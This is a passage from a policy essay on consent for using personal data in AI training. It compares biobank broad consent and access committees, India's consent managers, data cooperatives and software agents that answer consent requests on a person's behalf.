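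Supporters such as Mascalzoni and colleagues also say that individual choices don't replace committees. According to Eurac Research, the institute that runs CHRIS, an access committee checks whether each project falls within participants' consent. If it doesn't, the study asks participants for consent again. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* describes a separate committee that evaluates major changes and includes study participants and people from the local health service. RUDY has patient representatives on its access committee. For projects with companies, RUDY also consults a patient forum and asks participants for specific consent, according to *The RUDY study*.

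The two sides are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. Sheehan and colleagues don't rule out detailed choices, as long as researchers and the governance body decide which ones to offer, and CHRIS largely works this way. In 2018, when it began inviting people to new studies based on their genes, its researchers first asked participants how they wanted to handle individual results. The researchers kept the final say over the consent form, but they used the answers to rewrite its question so that it covered four types of result.

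*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes "dynamic broad consent" as a compromise. Patients would agree once to research in general, get regular news of finished and planned studies, for example through an app, and could then withdraw from everything or from particular studies. This would also suit many of the people interviewed for *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (2017). They were generally open to widening the scope of their consent, but often wanted the biobank to ask them, not just inform them.

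Willingness to leave decisions to a committee seems to depend on the research. Bruns and Winkler cite a survey in which most German cancer patients preferred broad consent to study-specific consent. But in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (2025), only 15% of respondents would donate cells to an institution that used broad consent, 36% would not, and 37% said it depended. Many of those who explained what it depended on wanted to know the nature and purpose of the research. Brain organoids are unusually sensitive, so the result probably overstates resistance to ordinary biobanks. AI training is at least as unfamiliar to most people, though, and its purposes are often less clear.

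### Which AI developers need someone's cooperation

Defenders of broad consent describe it as having three parts: people agree at the start, a committee controls later uses, and people can withdraw. A developer that copies Ruth's forum post has not asked her, answers to no such committee, and may never tell her that it has data she might want to withdraw. Biobanks' practice of not asking about every project is therefore a poor defence of training on people's data without asking at all.

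Bruns and Winkler come closer to offering such a defence, because they favour an opt-out for health records. But they justify it by the benefits of medical research, so the developer of a general chatbot would need to show that its model had comparable public value.

A committee also gets its power from controlling something that researchers need. Whether anyone could exercise similar power over an AI developer depends on where the developer gets its data:

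| Source of the data | Whose cooperation the developer needs | What someone acting for Ruth could do today |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or biobank records | The custodian's | Refuse access or set conditions |
| Conversations with the developer's own chatbot | Ruth's, where the law requires consent | Pass on her choice, or organise many users |
| Pages copied from the open web | Usually nobody's | Ask the website to block crawlers, or object to each developer |

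The chatbot company holds the data itself, so it doesn't have to persuade an outside custodian to release it. But it knows who its users are, and a law could require it to deal with someone who represents them.

### Access committees with public members

An access committee usually answers to the custodian that set it up. Patient or public members represent participants on the committee, but they don't necessarily influence its decisions. A custodian could show whether they do by publishing how often these members object to a project and what happens afterwards.

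When developers need health records, a committee can negotiate terms that no patient could get alone. It might insist that the developer keep the model's weights private, bar insurers from using the model and retire it by a certain date. It can also protect people who are not in the dataset, such as insurance applicants whose calls might be analysed by a model that detects depression.

A developer that scrapes the web has no reason to ask a committee for approval. To change this, a law would have to require approval from a public panel before anyone trained a large model on personal data. The panel couldn't read billions of pages, but it could rule on types of source, such as patients' forums, and on how the developer releases the model. This would delay new models and give a few people considerable power over the data used to train them, so the panel would need to publish its rules and allow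 appeals.

### India's consent managers

India's data protection law creates consent managers, companies that give people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent for many organisations to use their data. The person still makes each decision, and the manager passes it on. The law makes the manager accountable to that person and requires it to register with the national Data Protection Board. Under the 2025 rules, it must be an Indian company worth at least 20 million rupees, avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that use the data, and be unable to read the data that passes through its platform.

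The scheme's registration rules were due to take effect only in November 2026, so there is no record yet of how people use consent managers. The nearest precedent is in finance, where licensed "account aggregators" pass bank records to lenders and other firms if the customer consents. Tens of millions of Indians have used them. However, someone who wants a loan has a reason to use one, and few people have an equally pressing reason to review their AI training settings.

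Consent managers could cover some AI training. If Ruth lived in India and used five chatbots that relied on her consent, she might be able to withdraw it from all of them in one place. But the rules refer to organisations that have joined a manager's platform, so a manager may not help much with a developer that hasn't joined.

A consent manager couldn't stop a developer from copying Ruth's open forum posts, because Indian law doesn't require consent for data she made public herself. Lawmakers would first have to narrow this exemption, then require developers to check their training data with consent managers before training. A manager would be well placed to keep a suppression list, because it could verify Ruth's usernames once and tell each developer which posts to remove, without publishing a list of everyone who had refused. But it would also hold a record linking her accounts under different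 names, which would be valuable to a hacker.

California has imposed a similar duty on data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Residents can send one deletion request through a state website, and from August 2026 every registered broker has to check for new requests at least every 45 days. This shows that a government can make companies check for refusals from people who have never heard of them. But the law exempts much public information, and scraping pages to train a model doesn't by itself make a developer a broker.

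### Data cooperatives

A data cooperative belongs to the people whose data it manages. Switzerland's MIDATA, founded in 2015, lets people keep health data in personal accounts and decide for themselves which research projects may use it. An ethics board reviews the projects, and account holders can join the cooperative and vote on how it is run. Thousands of people have contributed to research through MIDATA, for example by recording their symptoms in a pollen allergy app. The model can therefore work for health studies, but these are far smaller in scale than a web corpus.

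A cooperative could also make decisions for its members. Suppose 50,000 arthritis patients pooled their records and elected a board to negotiate with developers. The board could offer the whole collection for training a medical model with private weights and refuse a request from an insurer. The cooperative would need a rule for members who disagreed, such as letting anyone keep their records out of a deal. Otherwise, a majority could commit a minority to research it objected to.

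Group decisions may also suit data that concerns several people. Teare and colleagues mention work on using dynamic consent for group decisions, including decisions by indigenous communities whose members give samples for genetic research. Neither Ruth nor her brother can fully control data about their inherited risks alone, so they might agree on rules for it together.

The board's bargaining power would depend on whether the developer could find a substitute for the members' data. Detailed medical records are scarce, so a refusal could matter. General web text is plentiful, and even losing 8% of a corpus barely affected the small language models that Fan and colleagues tested. If members had also described their symptoms on open forums, a developer could copy those posts without negotiating.

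To bind an AI developer, a cooperative would need the right to object for all its members at once, and the law would have to require developers to respond. European law already lets people authorise a non-profit body to bring data protection complaints for them, but it doesn't clearly provide for a single standing objection that every developer must honour. Even with the right to object, the cooperative would have to supply the usernames or page addresses that identify its members' posts.

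### Software that answers for a person

Software could make some of the decisions that people don't have time for. The simplest version applies fixed rules, such as the "always allow" and "never allow" answers in Ploug and Holm's grid. A language model could work from a description in Ruth's own words: "I'm happy to help with medical research, but not if insurers will use it." Because the description records her reasons, the software might detect a conflict that a ticked box wouldn't reveal, such as a cancer project that involves cloning.

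A related proposal uses AI to inform donors but leaves decisions to them. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) suggests linking each donated sample to a unique digital token. The token would record the sample's past and planned uses on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Donors would give broad consent at the start. At any time, they could ask a language model how researchers were using their sample, then change or withdraw their consent.

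Barnes and colleagues call this "demonstrated consent" and argue that it avoids the fatigue of repeated requests. They add a fourth test to those of Mikkelsen and colleagues, that a consent system should balance individual autonomy with justice and society's interest in medical progress. Savulescu, a co-author of the Barnes paper, also co-wrote Sheehan and colleagues' defence of broad consent. The Barnes paper also lists an affiliation with a company, AminoChain, which may have a commercial interest in the idea.

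Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, call the proposal promising but find several problems:

- A permanent ledger may conflict with the European right to have personal data erased.
- The language model may invent facts about a study, and nobody has said what error rate would be acceptable.
- Donors would see the ledger only through the language model, so they couldn't check the record for themselves.
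- It is unclear whether donors who never use the system would stay under broad consent or have to review it periodically.

Alexiou and colleagues ask why a private ledger that donors can't inspect would be any better than an ordinary database. The objection is strong because the main reason to use a blockchain is that people don't have to trust whoever keeps the records. They suggest letting donors inspect the ledger directly and making the language model optional. In a commentary published alongside theirs, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues warn that if the model explains a study differently to each donor, it may be legally hard to establish exactly what everyone agreed to.

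Mistakes would matter more if software made the decisions itself. If it answered 200 requests a year for Ruth and got 2% wrong, it would make four mistakes. If she checked 20 answers at random, she would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of them. Wrongly refusing a request would deprive a project of one person's data, but wrongly accepting one could put her data into a model that nobody can easily change. The software should therefore ask her when it is unsure, and refuse if she doesn't reply.

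It also matters who runs the software. A biobank or AI company benefits when people consent, so its software might favor consent. An independent consent manager or cooperative would have less reason to favor it, but an AI developer could still learn how the software evaluates requests and word its own to get them approved.

The main obstacle with developers that scrape the web is that they don't send Ruth a request. A browser can already answer for its user by sending the Global Privacy Control, a signal not to sell or share the user's data, to each website they visit. California requires many businesses to obey it. But the signal only reaches businesses whose websites the user visits. A crawler copies Ruth's posts from someone else's site, so her browser never contacts the developer. Her software could help only if developers had to look up her answer before training on her posts, and they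 could do that only for posts they could connect to her.
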